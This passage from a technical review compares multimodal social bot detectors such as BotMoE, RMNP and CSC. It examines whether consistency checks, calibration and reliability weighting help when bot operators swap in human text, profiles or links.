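Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on the original TwiBot-20 data and then altered the bots in the test set. They replaced 10% to 100% of the bots' text and metadata features with those of randomly chosen humans. For links, they added random ones between bots and humans, increasing the number of such links by 10% to 100%.

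With full replacement, false text reduced BotMoE's accuracy by 9.9%. Liu and colleagues give a single figure of 23.9% for both graph and metadata. Detectors that used one kind of evidence did much worse. RoBERTa, which used only text, fell below 50% accuracy with false text, and SGBot, which used metadata, fell from 76.75% to 35.93% with false metadata.

Bots make up 54% of the 1,183 accounts in this test set, so a program that labeled every account human would score 46%. Under attack, SGBot scored lower than that because it also flagged some humans as bots. The attack did not change the humans' metadata, so SGBot's score fell 41 percentage points entirely because it missed bots it had previously caught, about 75 of every 100 bots in the test set.

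It is unclear whether BotMoE's figures are percentage points or relative declines. If its classifications of humans stayed the same, it missed 16 to 18 more of every 100 bots when given false text, and 39 to 44 more when given false metadata. BotMoE's published accuracy and F1 imply that it normally detects about 94% of bots, so it would still have detected about three quarters of those with false text and about half of those with false metadata. These are estimates, partly because the starting scores in this test may differ from the published ones. SGBot, for example, started about 5 points below its accuracy in the paper's main results.

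BotMoE clearly withstood the attack better than the detectors that relied only on the altered modality. Liu and colleagues attribute this to using the three modalities together and to measuring their consistency, but a comparison with SGBot and RoBERTa can't separate these two effects.

### Did the consistency vector help?

A better comparison is with RGT, which uses text, metadata and links but has no consistency vector. As Feng and colleagues describe it, RGT applies attention to an account's neighbours within each type of link and then to the types of link, without comparing modalities. Liu and colleagues report that RGT and BotMoE had the smallest declines of all the detectors they tested, though they show RGT's decline only in a chart, so its exact size is uncertain. Because RGT declined little without a consistency check, the result suggests that the extra modalities are the main reason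 for the small declines. BotMoE stayed ahead of RGT, but it had started ahead, and it differs from RGT in its experts and its transformer as well as in its consistency vector.

The ablations leave the same uncertainty because Liu and colleagues replaced the entire fusion layer, including the transformer and the consistency vector, with simpler ways of combining the three modalities.

| How BotMoE combines the modalities | TwiBot-20 accuracy |
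|---|---|
| Transformer and consistency vector | 87.76% |
| Average | 87.37% |
| Minimum | 87.23% |
| Simple neural network | 87.07% |
| Maximum | 87.03% |

Taking the average lowered accuracy by 0.39 percentage points, or about five accounts out of 1,183. That drop combines the contributions of the transformer and the consistency vector, z_con. No version removed only z_con, so its own contribution could be smaller. Results from five runs of BotMoE typically varied by about 0.2 points. The ablation also used only unaltered accounts.

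In another of BotMoE's ablations, Liu and colleagues removed one encoder at a time and retrained the detector. The table compares the accuracy lost by removing each encoder with the loss from false evidence in the manipulation test.

| Evidence | Encoder removed, detector retrained | Evidence false, detector not retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 points | 9.9% |
| Metadata | 0.7 points | 23.9% |
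| Links | 7.2 points | 23.9% |

BotMoE would have been far more accurate without a metadata encoder than it was with false metadata. If it had detected that the metadata did not fit and ignored them, its accuracy should have stayed near 87%. Accuracy could even have risen, because every altered account in the test was a bot, so signs of alteration would have been strong evidence that an account was a bot. The fall of 23.9% suggests that BotMoE mostly treated the false metadata as evidence that the accounts were human.

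This comparison is not exact. The graph encoder has its own copy of the metadata, so removing the metadata encoder did not remove all of that evidence. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they replaced both copies in the manipulation test. BotMoE was also not trained on accounts altered in this way, so it could not learn what their attention patterns looked like. Training on accounts with mismatched modalities might make the consistency vector more useful, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

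The test favoured a consistency check in one respect, because replacing a bot's metadata with a random human's almost inevitably creates a mismatch. A bot that posts about football in Spanish might get the profile data of an American senator, with a verified badge and two million followers. A real operator would probably choose a profile that suited the posts, as Petra's operator does with a hiking biography and hiking photographs. The section on attackers who alter several kinds of evidence covers operators who know about the check and try to match everything.

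### Attention is not the same as agreement

The consistency vector may also fail to measure agreement for a more basic reason. An attention weight shows how much one vector contributes to the update of another. Training adjusts the queries and keys to make the final classification more accurate, and it doesn't require the weights to be higher when vectors agree.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for human-like evidence and the second for bot-like evidence. An account's text vector is (1, 0) and its links vector is (0, 1), so they contradict each other. The network could learn a query matrix that swaps the two numbers and a key matrix that leaves them unchanged. The text's query is then (0, 1), which has a dot product of 1 with the links' key and 0 with the text's own key. The text's query therefore gives the most attention weight to the links, which contradict the text. Another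 network could learn to give the most weight to evidence that agrees, and reach the same accuracy by using its other layers differently.

Softmax also discards some information that a check would need, because it keeps only the differences between scores in a row. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 produce the same weights (a third each) as scores of −2, −2 and −2. Even if high scores did indicate agreement, an account whose modalities all fit well could have the same attention matrix as one whose modalities all fit badly.

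A classifier can still learn to use the matrix if bots and humans in the training data tend to produce different patterns, whatever those patterns mean. But a new kind of manipulation may produce a different pattern, and a moderator cannot tell from a high or low weight which parts of an account contradict each other.

Liu and colleagues' case study illustrates the ambiguity. They examined a bot with ordinary-looking retweets, an excessive number of posts and mostly bot neighbours. BotMoE gave more weight to the graph and metadata than to the text. Liu and colleagues call these weights consistency scores in the figure, but treat them as the contribution of each modality in the discussion. A modality could contribute little because it contradicts the others, repeats them or contains nothing useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that BotMoE lacks direct evidence of which modality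 contributes most.

### BotMoE in later comparisons

Other researchers have since run BotMoE alongside their own detectors and found weaker results. In *BotUmc*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured BotMoE's accuracy on TwiBot-20 at 84.22% and RGT's at 85.20%. This reverses the order in the original paper, where BotMoE had 87.76% and RGT 86.60%. BotMoE also scored lower than RGT on Cresci-15, at 95.30% compared with 96.89%.

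BotUmc scored 87.37% on TwiBot-20, which is higher than the score its designers measured for BotMoE but lower than the one Liu and colleagues reported. The lower BotMoE score doesn't prove that the original was wrong, because researchers often put less effort into tuning a rival detector than their own. But the two BotMoE scores differ by 3.5 points, about nine times the benefit that Liu and colleagues found from the whole fusion layer. On TwiBot-22, the two papers report identical BotMoE scores, down to the variation between runs, so the later paper probably copied them and isn't an independent check.

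BotMoE also struggled with some bots that use language models. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) tested it on two datasets of such bots. Fox8-23 has 1,140 accounts that posted language-model text on the real platform, matched with 1,140 humans, while BotSim-24 contains simulated bots. The table also includes SeBot, a graph detector from 2024.

| Detector | Fox8-23 accuracy | BotSim-24 accuracy | BotSim-24 bots caught |
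|---|---|---|---|
| BotMoE | 93.20% | 66.25% | 43% |
| SeBot | 93.42% | 60.00% | 36% |
| TRACE-Bot | 98.46% | 97.50% | 99.5% |

TRACE-Bot joins a vector for profile text to one for behaviour and other numerical data, including estimates of whether a language model wrote the posts. It has no consistency check. Its advantage may have little to do with combining modalities. A version that used only personal information from the profile matched the full detector's accuracy on Fox8-23 and exceeded it on BotSim-24, at 99.00%. A rich set of profile fields evidently reveals differences between the bots and humans in these datasets, some of which BotMoE's eight fields may have missed.

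A related result suggests that any fusion layer may have little to add on older data either. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (2026) compared metadata alone with metadata, text and profile images combined, using a balanced sample from TwiBot-22. Using all three gave the best overall performance, but most of the improvements were not statistically significant. The text and image models were frozen during training, so models adapted to bot detection might contribute more. The accounts were also unaltered, so the experiment can't show whether text and images would help when the metadata are false.

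### Training the modalities to agree

BotSAI does almost the opposite of a consistency check. In *Enhancing Twitter Bot Detection via Multimodal Invariant Representations*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained its metadata, text and graph vectors to become more alike. They reasoned that all three reflect the same user's intentions, so what they share should help a detector judge whether the user is genuine.

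BotSAI converts each modality into two vectors. The "invariant" vector is meant to contain what the modalities share, and the "specific" vector what is peculiar to one of them. The three invariant vectors come from a single encoder, while each modality has its own encoder for the specific vector. Attention then combines all six. Training minimises

L = L_task + αL_sim + βL_diff + γL_recon

The first term penalises incorrect classifications. L_sim penalises differences between the invariant vectors, L_diff penalises overlap in content between the invariant and specific vectors, and L_recon penalises failure to reconstruct the original modality from the two together. The coefficients weight the last three terms. On TwiBot-20, α was 0.7, β was 0.3 and γ was 1.

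Gong and colleagues report that BotSAI was 0.81% more accurate than the previous best detector on TwiBot-20 and 2.21% more accurate on MGTAB. In their ablation, adding only invariant vectors improved on a version with neither kind, adding only specific vectors made little difference, and using both worked best. Shared information therefore seems to help on ordinary accounts, but Gong and colleagues did not test BotSAI on manipulated ones.

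The direction of links did matter on MGTAB, where using only follower links gave 3.12% higher accuracy than using only links to accounts the user follows. This fits the earlier distinction between links that need someone else's consent and links an operator can create alone, although these bots were also unaltered.

*SeBot* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) also trains different vectors to agree, but derives all three from the graph. The first describes an account's place in the communities of the whole network, the second describes the communities around the account, and the third summarises its neighbours after some links are randomly removed. As in BotSSCL, a contrastive loss brings each account's vectors together. All three vectors start from data that includes both text and metadata, so SeBot never compares one modality with another.

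SeBot has another feature that is closer to a check. When it updates an account's vector, it gives each neighbour a weight close to 1 or −1. Suppose scores run from −1 for a typical human to 1 for a typical bot, and a bot with a score of 0.6 disguises itself by following four humans with scores of −0.8. The mean of the bot's score and its neighbours' average is −0.1, which looks slightly human. If SeBot gives the humans a weight of −1, they contribute 0.8 instead and the result is 0.7, so the disguise raises the bot's score.

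This works only if the network detects that the bot differs from its neighbours. Like GNNGuard, it relies partly on features that the operator can change. If the disguise is good enough to receive a weight of 1, the human neighbours still help the bot avoid detection.

SeBot reached 87.24% accuracy on TwiBot-20, against 86.57% for RGT. Replacing the component that includes the positive and negative weights with an ordinary one lowered accuracy to 86.35% on TwiBot-20 but made almost no difference on MGTAB. The experiments did not include an ablation of the contrastive loss or a test with manipulated features.

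SeBot's lead almost disappeared in a later comparison. *Certainly Bot Or Not?* (2025), which introduced RMNP, reported 85.90% for SeBot on TwiBot-20 and 85.87% for a plain detector that used the same input features, with one encoder per modality and a simple classifier. On MGTAB, the plain detector was slightly ahead, with 91.33% to SeBot's 91.06%.

### Could alignment hide a mismatch?

Training modalities to agree could remove the disagreement that a consistency check is meant to detect. In the earlier example of an account that scored 0.1 on text and 0.9 on links, training the two vectors to be alike might move both scores to about 0.5. That would close the gap between the scores, though the account would still look moderately suspicious.

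The risk depends on what the training penalises. BotSAI's L_sim compares distributions. If one account scores 0.2 on text and 0.8 on links, and another scores the reverse, the two modalities have the same average and spread, so L_sim can be zero even though each account has a gap of 0.6. A contrastive loss like SeBot's, applied to modalities instead of views of the graph, would be more likely to close the gap because it compares vectors from the same account. BotSAI's specific vectors offer further protection because the reconstruction term encourages the network to keep details in them that the invariant vectors leave out, and a later layer might still find the mismatch there.

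Mixing modalities can reduce the differences between them, just as training them to agree can. In one account that Lei and colleagues examined, BIC's exchange gave the graph about 95% or more of the weight in both new vectors, so the two were almost identical regardless of the text. BIC's consistency vector compares posts and does not depend on the difference between text and graph, but a check that compared text with links after the exchange would find little difference to measure.

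Some alignment can still help, because a detector can't compare a vector of follower counts with a vector of hiking posts until both are in a common form. If it learned this conversion from genuine accounts only, the modalities of genuine accounts would agree closely, and a bot with borrowed posts might stand out. BotSAI instead aligns bots and humans together, so it also learns to make the modalities of disguised bots agree.

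*Certainly Bot Or Not?* raises a different objection, that reducing inconsistency between modalities may make a detector less accurate on genuine humans. Its results for ECML, a general method for combining conflicting evidence, don't clearly show such a loss. ECML was about as accurate as the plain detector on TwiBot-20 and MGTAB and about one point less accurate on Cresci-15. But these are overall accuracies, which could hide a drop on humans offset by a gain on bots.

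None of these experiments measured whether alignment makes manipulated accounts harder to detect. One way to avoid the problem is to train a separate detector for each modality and compare their scores directly, as Qian, Zhao and Niu do in *CSC* (2026).

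## Comparing the verdicts of separate detectors

If each modality has its own detector, any disagreement stays visible until the final decision. Suppose four detectors give one account bot scores of 0.9 for links, 0.5 for profile, 0.1 for text and 0.8 for behaviour, and give a second account 0.575 on all four. Both accounts average 0.575, but the range (highest score minus lowest) is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second.

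A detector can use this difference in two ways. Reliability weighting gives less weight to scores that appear less reliable. Ignoring the first account's text score would raise the average to 0.73, while ignoring its link score would lower it to 0.47. An inconsistency score uses the disagreement as further evidence about the account. Both methods need comparable scores, because a text detector's 0.1 and a graph detector's 0.1 may correspond to very different chances that an account is a bot.

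A simpler rule is to take the highest bot score. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) describes an ensemble that does this with a separate classifier for each class of bot. For the four scores above, the rule would give 0.9. An operator would then have to disguise every modality to avoid being flagged, but one detector's mistake would be enough to flag a human.

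### Putting the scores on one scale

A common way to calibrate scores, so that about 80% of the accounts that score 0.8 are bots, is Platt scaling, which Qian and colleagues use in CSC. It converts a raw score p into a calibrated score q:

q = σ( a · logit(p) + b )

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ is its inverse, which turns any number back into a score between 0 and 1. The program chooses a and b to fit a validation set of labelled accounts that it keeps out of the detector's training data. If a is 0.5 and b is −1, a raw score of 0.9 drops to 0.52 because the detector's high scores were too high, while a raw score of 0.1 was about right and becomes 0.11.

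Platt scaling with a positive slope a preserves each detector's ranking of accounts, so each detector's AUC stays the same. It can change the fused ranking, because an overconfident detector no longer dominates the average.

The clearest evidence that calibration helps comes from an older ensemble with no consistency check. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) combines two feature-based models, two text models and four graph models, calibrating each one and learning a fixed weight for it. The table gives the accuracy on TwiBot-22 accounts that experts had labelled.

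| Version of BotPercent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 73.1% |
| Equal weights | 70.8% |
| No graph models | 65.9% |
| No calibration | 65.3% |
| No feature-based models | 64.9% |
| No text models | 62.7% |

Removing calibration cost 7.8 percentage points, about as much as removing a whole type of model. The learned weights added only 2.3 points.

BotPercent was also robust to false verification data. Tan and colleagues marked every account as verified, then every account as unverified, then assigned the badge at random. BotPercent's F1 stayed between 0.656 and 0.672. BotRGCN and RGT scored almost zero when every account had the badge, because they classified nearly all of them as human. BotPercent's text models, which don't use the badge, have about 29% of the total weight, and its other models use many other features as well.

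This result shows that an ensemble can tolerate one false field even if it doesn't check whether its models agree. But the researchers changed the badges of both humans and bots, which is more like a change in platform policy than an operator disguising bots. An operator could also alter more than one field.

### How RMNP decides what to trust

BotPercent gives its text models the same weight for every account, whether or not the text is genuine. RMNP, the detector in *Certainly Bot Or Not?*, calculates new weights for each account. It has separate encoders for metadata, text and links. For each modality, another network compares the account with 100 learned reference examples, half bots and half humans, and produces a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on its estimate of the account's hidden vector. A narrower curve means the estimate is less uncertain.

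RMNP combines the curves by multiplying them. If each vector is a single number, and ignoring one further term, the centre of the combined curve is

μ = Σ bₘTₘμₘ / Σ bₘTₘ

where μₘ is the centre for modality m, Tₘ is its precision (1 divided by the variance, so narrow curves have high precision) and bₘ is the weight that RMNP gives it.

Suppose −1 represents a typical human and 1 a typical bot. A bot has copied a human's profile, so its metadata curve is centred on −1 with a precision of 4. Its text curve is centred on 0 and its link curve on 1, each with a precision of 1. With equal weights, the combined centre is (−4 + 0 + 1) / 6 = −0.5, which looks human because the network is most confident about the false metadata.

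This is a known weakness of multiplying distributions. Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, note that one overconfident model can effectively rule out an outcome the others favour. They proposed raising each distribution to a power that reflects its reliability, which is the role of bₘ. On one of their three datasets, this cut the standardised error from 0.438 to 0.060. Their models predicted numbers, and nobody was manipulating the inputs. They set each power by how much the model's distribution narrowed once it had data, and warned that such narrowing does not guarantee a reliable prediction.

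RMNP gets its weights from a gating network, which reads the vectors of all three modalities and outputs an amount of evidence eₘ for trusting each one:

bₘ = eₘ / S, η = 3 / S, where S = Σ(eₘ + 1)

The remainder, η, is the gating network's own uncertainty. If the evidence is 1 for metadata, 2 for text and 14 for links, S is 20. The weights are then 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70, and η is 0.15. With these weights, the centre in the example moves from −0.5 to (−0.2 + 0 + 0.7) / 1.0 = 0.5, so the account looks like a bot. If the gating network's evidence is zero for every modality, all three weights are zero and η is 1. RMNP then uses its prior, a curve for the average account, which the formula above leaves out.

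Two parts of the training shape these weights. One rewards the gating network for trusting modalities whose curves narrow most, as Cao and Fleet's method does. Used alone, this could increase the weight of a convincing disguise. The other part, the conflict penalty, reduces trust in modalities that give wrong answers. For each modality, it adds up the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities:

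cₘ = |y_bot − ŷ_bot| + |y_human − ŷ_human|

If the account is a bot and its metadata indicate a 10% chance that it is one, cₘ for the metadata is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If its links indicate a 90% chance, cₘ for the links is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Training then pushes the metadata's evidence towards zero nine times as hard as the links' evidence.

Despite its name, the conflict penalty compares each modality with the correct label, not with the other modalities. A platform has no correct label for a new account, so the gating network must identify an unreliable modality from the three vectors alone. It may learn to treat some combinations as suspicious, but RMNP does not explicitly measure agreement between modalities.

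### What reliability weighting added

The researchers tested versions of RMNP on MGTAB, running each five times. Two rows below show other detectors with the same encoders. One is MNP, the method RMNP extends, which treats all modalities as equally reliable. The other is a plain detector that uses a simple classifier instead of the bell curves.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RMNP | 92.70% | 87.44% |
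| Without the reward for confidence | 92.44% | 86.97% |
| Without the conflict penalty | 92.12% | 86.78% |
| Gating network without its own uncertainty | 91.41% | 85.86% |
| Plain detector | 91.33% | 84.31% |
| MNP | 90.55% | 81.95% |
| RMNP without links | 86.91% | 79.06% |
| RMNP without metadata | 86.16% | 76.18% |
| RMNP without text | 83.56% | 73.74% |

The conflict penalty raised accuracy by 0.58 percentage points, or about six accounts in a test set of roughly 1,020. Results typically varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs. Removing a modality lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 9.1 points, at least ten times as much as removing the penalty did.

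RMNP scored 1.37 points higher than the plain detector and 2.15 points higher than MNP. The 2.15-point gap appears to be the full effect of reliability weighting, but part of it only offsets the loss from multiplying the curves with equal weight, which left MNP below the plain detector.

The penalty may matter more on datasets other than MGTAB. The researchers tuned its strength for each dataset, setting it to 0.01 on MGTAB, 0.3 on TwiBot-20, and 0.4 on Cresci-15. They reported no ablation on the last two, where RMNP outscored the plain detector by 1.17 and 5.01 points, respectively.

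RMNP's designers tested its robustness by adding random links between humans and bots in MGTAB. At the highest proportion, 0.9, RMNP's accuracy fell by only about 2%, and it was still more accurate than the four other detectors at a proportion of 0.1. The designers tried no other kind of manipulation, and random links are a weaker test than optimised ones. Nobody has tested RMNP with copied profiles or posts, the disguises that its designers say motivated it.

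The link test is also weak evidence of whether RMNP can recognise a false modality. After the attack, its accuracy was still about 91%, compared with 87% without any link data, so the altered links were still useful and there was no reason for RMNP to ignore them. The researchers did not repeat the test without the conflict penalty, so the penalty's contribution under attack is unknown.

RMNP also transferred poorly to other datasets. After training on TwiBot-20, it had an AUC of 0.927 on that dataset's test accounts but 0.498 on Cresci-15, no better than guessing. The researchers describe its AUC of 0.652 on MGTAB as around 0.5, but it is clearly higher. Reliability weighting made little difference on MGTAB, since MNP reached 0.648. RMNP's uncertainty was higher for bots from the two unfamiliar datasets. A platform could use this to send such accounts to human moderators, but RMNP's scores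 still could not separate bots from humans in Cresci-15.

### When the estimate of reliability is wrong

An attacker may be able to fool the part of the system that decides what to trust. Xu, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, designed ECML to produce a decision and a reliability estimate for each source of data. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, tested ECML on images described by several sets of features, using a white-box gradient method to attack one randomly chosen set per image.

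On PIE, a collection of face images, ECML's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 41.6%. Its estimated uncertainty also fell, when it should have risen as ECML made more mistakes. Training ECML on attacked examples raised its accuracy under attack from 18% to 91% on Fashion, another image dataset, but lowered it to 7.5% on PIE.

Wang and colleagues then built a method that trains its reliability estimator on attacked examples before training the rest of the system. Its accuracy on PIE under attack was 89.0%, compared with 51.6% without that first step. These attacks make many tiny changes to image features, which an operator can't do to a profile. The results still show that a reliability estimate can fail under an attack that was not in its training data, and RMNP's gating network was trained only on unaltered accounts.

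Another approach, proposed in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026), is to give more weight to sources that are certain and agree with the others. This suits random faults, which usually affect one source at a time, but it could backfire against an operator who disguises both profile and posts. If the profile and posts had bot scores of 0.1 and the links had a score of 0.9, the system would discount the links, the only evidence the operator had not disguised.

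Yang and colleagues' BotUmc makes two versions of the same social graph, gets a verdict and an uncertainty from each, and keeps the more certain verdict rather than weighing conflicting ones. Both versions start from the same text and metadata, so a convincing disguise could make both verdicts wrong. Like the simple product of curves, this rule also favours a verdict that is confidently wrong.

### CSC: disagreement as a fifth opinion

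CSC, which Qian and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference CIKM in November 2026, measures disagreement directly. It has four detectors, which the paper calls experts: graph (G), profile (P), text (T) and structured features (D), meaning statistics about behaviour and interactions. After calibrating their scores, it adds a fifth, the inconsistency expert (C). This is a small classifier that receives:

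- the four calibrated scores
- their variance and range
- the gaps between the graph score and each of the others, |G − T|, |G − P| and |G − D|
- measures of whether the profile fits the behaviour, such as how complete the profile is, how active the account is and how far its followers and followed accounts are out of balance.

For the account with scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the variance is 0.097, the range is 0.8 and the three gaps are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. For the account with four scores of 0.575, all five numbers are zero. The inconsistency expert produces its own bot score, which CSC calibrates in the same way as the others. The final score is a weighted average:

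s = Σ wₘqₘ, where every wₘ ≥ 0 and Σ wₘ = 1

The sum covers all five experts, and CSC flags the account if s reaches a threshold. A search finds the weights and threshold that give the highest F1 on the validation set. The weights are the same for every account, so CSC, unlike RMNP, can't give text less weight for one suspicious account. Only the inconsistency expert's score can respond to that account's pattern.

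Suppose all five weights are 0.2, and the inconsistency expert gives the first account a score of 0.9 and the second 0.5. Their final scores are 0.64 and 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would now separate them.

The four experts are not completely independent. The graph expert also uses text and structured features as inputs, so false text could affect both the text score and the graph score. The gap between them might then be smaller than it should be.

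### Separating calibration, weights and inconsistency

BotMoE's designers never removed the consistency vector alone, but Qian and colleagues ran the equivalent test by comparing five ways of combining the experts on TwiBot-22. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of bots across groups of accounts with similar scores.

| Fusion method | F1 | AUC | Calibration error | Threshold |
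|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, equal weights | 0.5887 | 0.7807 | 0.2626 | 0.68 |
| Raw scores, chosen weights | 0.5908 | 0.7808 | 0.2643 | 0.70 |
| Calibrated scores, equal weights | 0.5918 | 0.7807 | 0.0899 | 0.18 |
| Calibrated scores, chosen weights | 0.5953 | 0.7809 | 0.0905 | 0.20 |
| The same with the inconsistency expert | 0.5956 | 0.7809 | 0.0855 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved the accuracy of the scores as probabilities by far the most, cutting the error by about two thirds. It also raised F1 by 0.003 to 0.005. Choosing the weights raised F1 by another 0.002 to 0.004. The inconsistency expert raised F1 by 0.0003 and left the AUC unchanged to four decimal places.

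Results for the full system typically varied by 0.0023 between runs, about eight times the inconsistency expert's effect. In a second table in the same paper, the final system has an F1 of 0.5940 instead of 0.5956, a discrepancy five times the effect. The inconsistency expert reduced the calibration error slightly further, from 0.0905 to 0.0855. Even these small changes may not come from measuring disagreement, because the expert also receives the original scores and new information about the profile and behaviour.

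The choice of threshold mattered far more. With the final system's scores unchanged, using a fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered F1 from 0.594 to 0.436. The calibrated scores are mostly low, so 0.5 misses many bots. Choosing a threshold requires labelled accounts similar to those the detector will be used on, and the best value could shift as operators change their methods.

Combining experts also helped less than one might expect. The second table compares the stages of fusion on two datasets.

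| Version | TwiBot-22 F1 | TwiBot-20 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph detector alone | 0.5802 | 0.8839 |
| Best other detector alone | 0.5903 | 0.8820 |
| Average of graph and other detectors | 0.5907 | 0.8779 |
| The same with calibration | 0.5918 | 0.8831 |
| Final system | 0.5940 | 0.8827 |

On TwiBot-20, the best graph detector had a slightly higher F1 than the final system, but the final system had a higher AUC (0.933 compared with 0.926). On TwiBot-22, fusion added less than 0.004 to the F1 of the best single detector. These accounts were unaltered, so the table can't show how much combining detectors would help if one of them received false data.

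CSC led the other detectors in the paper's main comparison on TwiBot-22, with an F1 of 0.596 compared with 0.577 for BotRGCN. On TwiBot-20, its lead over RGT was only 0.002. The inconsistency expert does not explain either lead, and Qian and colleagues describe it as a minor correction.

### Where the experts disagree most

A small average effect could hide a large benefit for a few accounts. Qian and colleagues therefore divided the 100,000 test accounts in TwiBot-22 into three equal groups by how much the four experts disagreed. They counted how many decisions the inconsistency expert corrected and how many it made wrong.

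| Disagreement | Accounts | F1 without it | F1 with it | Corrected | Made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33,333 | 0.3687 | 0.3687 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 33,333 | 0.6478 | 0.6478 | 4 | 9 |
| High | 33,334 | 0.5975 | 0.5981 | 96 | 38 |

In the high-disagreement group, the expert corrected 96 wrong decisions and changed 38 correct ones to wrong. That imbalance is too large to be chance, so the expert seems to detect something real, but the net gain was 58 of 33,334 accounts. In the other two groups combined, it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Over the whole test set, it removed a net 52 errors, while CSC's accuracy of 72.5% implies about 27,500.

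F1 was lowest where the experts agreed. Bots may be rarer in that group, which would lower F1 even if the detectors worked equally well there. Still, some of these errors must be bots that all four experts scored as human, and a measure of disagreement cannot flag them.

Qian and colleagues warn that disagreement can also come from missing data, noise in one modality or a weak expert, so it is not evidence of a bot on its own. For example, a person who joined last week has few followers and posts, which leaves some experts with little data. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison that found low agreement between detectors on the same accounts. In the paper's own study, combining detectors' predictions with users' reports of suspected bots worked better than using either alone.

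The range also doesn't show which score is higher. An account with a graph score of 0.9 and a text score of 0.1 has the same range, 0.8, as one with the scores reversed. The first might be a bot with copied posts, and the second a real person who writes formulaic posts about work. The inconsistency expert therefore receives the scores as well as the gaps. It can learn that one pattern is more typical of bots than the other, but only if the training data contain enough examples of each.

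### Replacing bots' posts with human text

Qian and colleagues also tested CSC on altered accounts. They replaced the text of selected TwiBot-22 bots with matched text from humans and left the links, profiles and behaviour unchanged. The test set contained equal numbers of bots and humans, but the paper doesn't give its size.

| Text expert | F1 | Bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.9217 | 100% |
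| Matched human text | 0.6780 | 60% |

These figures imply that the text expert wrongly flagged about 17% of the humans both before and after the swap, so the whole loss came from missed bots. The text expert caught every bot before the swap, which suggests that the researchers chose bots it had already detected. On the full TwiBot-22 test set, no single expert had an F1 much above 0.59.

Surprisingly, the text expert still flagged 60% of the disguised bots but only 17% of the humans. If the bots' new text had come from random humans, the two rates should have been similar. The matching may have favoured human text that resembled the bots' original posts, which would make the disguise weaker than one an operator chose in order to look human.

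Qian and colleagues report that the graph expert and the combined systems remained stable, but give no figures for them. They also don't say whether they replaced the text the graph expert uses as input. If they left it unchanged, the graph score would have stayed the same because of how the experiment was designed.

The researchers report that the inconsistency expert added little in this test too, even though the swap created the mismatch it was built to detect. The text now looked human, while the other evidence still looked like a bot's. The ordinary weighted average may have already caught most of these bots, leaving few to correct. Another possibility is that CSC trained the inconsistency expert on unaltered accounts, so its training included few mismatches of this kind. Without scores for the combined systems, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

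## Attackers who alter several kinds of evidence together

The test on CSC's text expert changed only the bots' posts, so their profiles and links still looked like those of bots. Suppose a bot's profile, text and links each score 0.9 for bot likelihood. If the operator fakes the text and its score drops to 0.1, the mismatch with the other two scores can reveal the change. If the operator fakes the profile as well, the unaltered links become the exception, and a detector that follows the majority will discount them. If the operator fakes all three, the scores agree and a consistency check finds no mismatch.

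A check that measures only the size of the disagreement doesn't have to decide which modality is false. The range is 0.8 whether the operator fakes one modality or two. But the check needs a lot of influence to outweigh the disguise. Suppose a detector adds w times the range to the average of three equal scores, and the operator lowers k of them by d. The average falls by kd/3, and if k is 1 or 2, the range rises by d. The final score changes by

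d(w − k/3)

Disguising one modality therefore raises the account's score if w is above 1/3, and disguising two raises it only if w is above 2/3. With w at 0.7, the detector would also add 0.35 to the score of a real person whose modalities differ by 0.5. If the operator disguises all three, the range stays at zero and the score falls by d, whatever w is.

CSC learns its rule from data instead of using a fixed penalty, but a bot operator still controls much of its input. An operator who knows about the check can look for changes that lower the bot score while keeping the disagreement small.

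### One false source out of three

Outside bot detection, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on a single source of data in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. They attacked models that combine three sources, including one that recognised actions in kitchen videos from images, motion and sound. Small, calculated changes to any one source cut the model's accuracy at naming the verb for each action from 59.0% to 0.2% or less, even though the other two sources were unaltered.

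Their defence adds a network that compares the three sources and outputs four probabilities: one for each source being false and one for all three being genuine. The system also has four ways of combining the sources. Three of them leave out one source each, and the fourth uses everything. The result is

z = Σ oᵢeᵢ

where oᵢ is a probability from the comparison network and eᵢ is the output of the matching combination. If the network is 90% sure that the sound is false, 90% of the result comes from images and motion alone.

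| Fusion method | No attack | Images attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors | 59.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Learned weights, trained on attacked examples | 60.9% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 21.3% |
| Consistency check, trained on attacked examples | 61.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Researchers remove the attacked source | – | 55.8% | 50.0% | 53.9% |

The second and third methods were both trained on attacked examples, so the gap between them measures the effect of checking consistency more directly than any comparison in the bot experiments. The attacker also knew about the check. This is good evidence that a consistency check can work when one of three sources is false.

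The comparison network worked better where the sources contained overlapping information. On a driving dataset with a camera image and two depth maps of the same scene, it gave the right answer at least 93% of the time. On the kitchen videos, it wrongly identified a source as altered in a third of the unaltered clips. A bot detector's sources probably resemble the kitchen videos more, since a follower count is a weak predictor of what a person posts.

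The network also did worse when it compared the outputs of separate models instead of their internal vectors, which hold more information. On the kitchen videos, it recognised false motion data 41% of the time from outputs and 89% of the time from vectors. CSC compares a single output score from each expert, so it may be discarding information that would help it find a mismatch.

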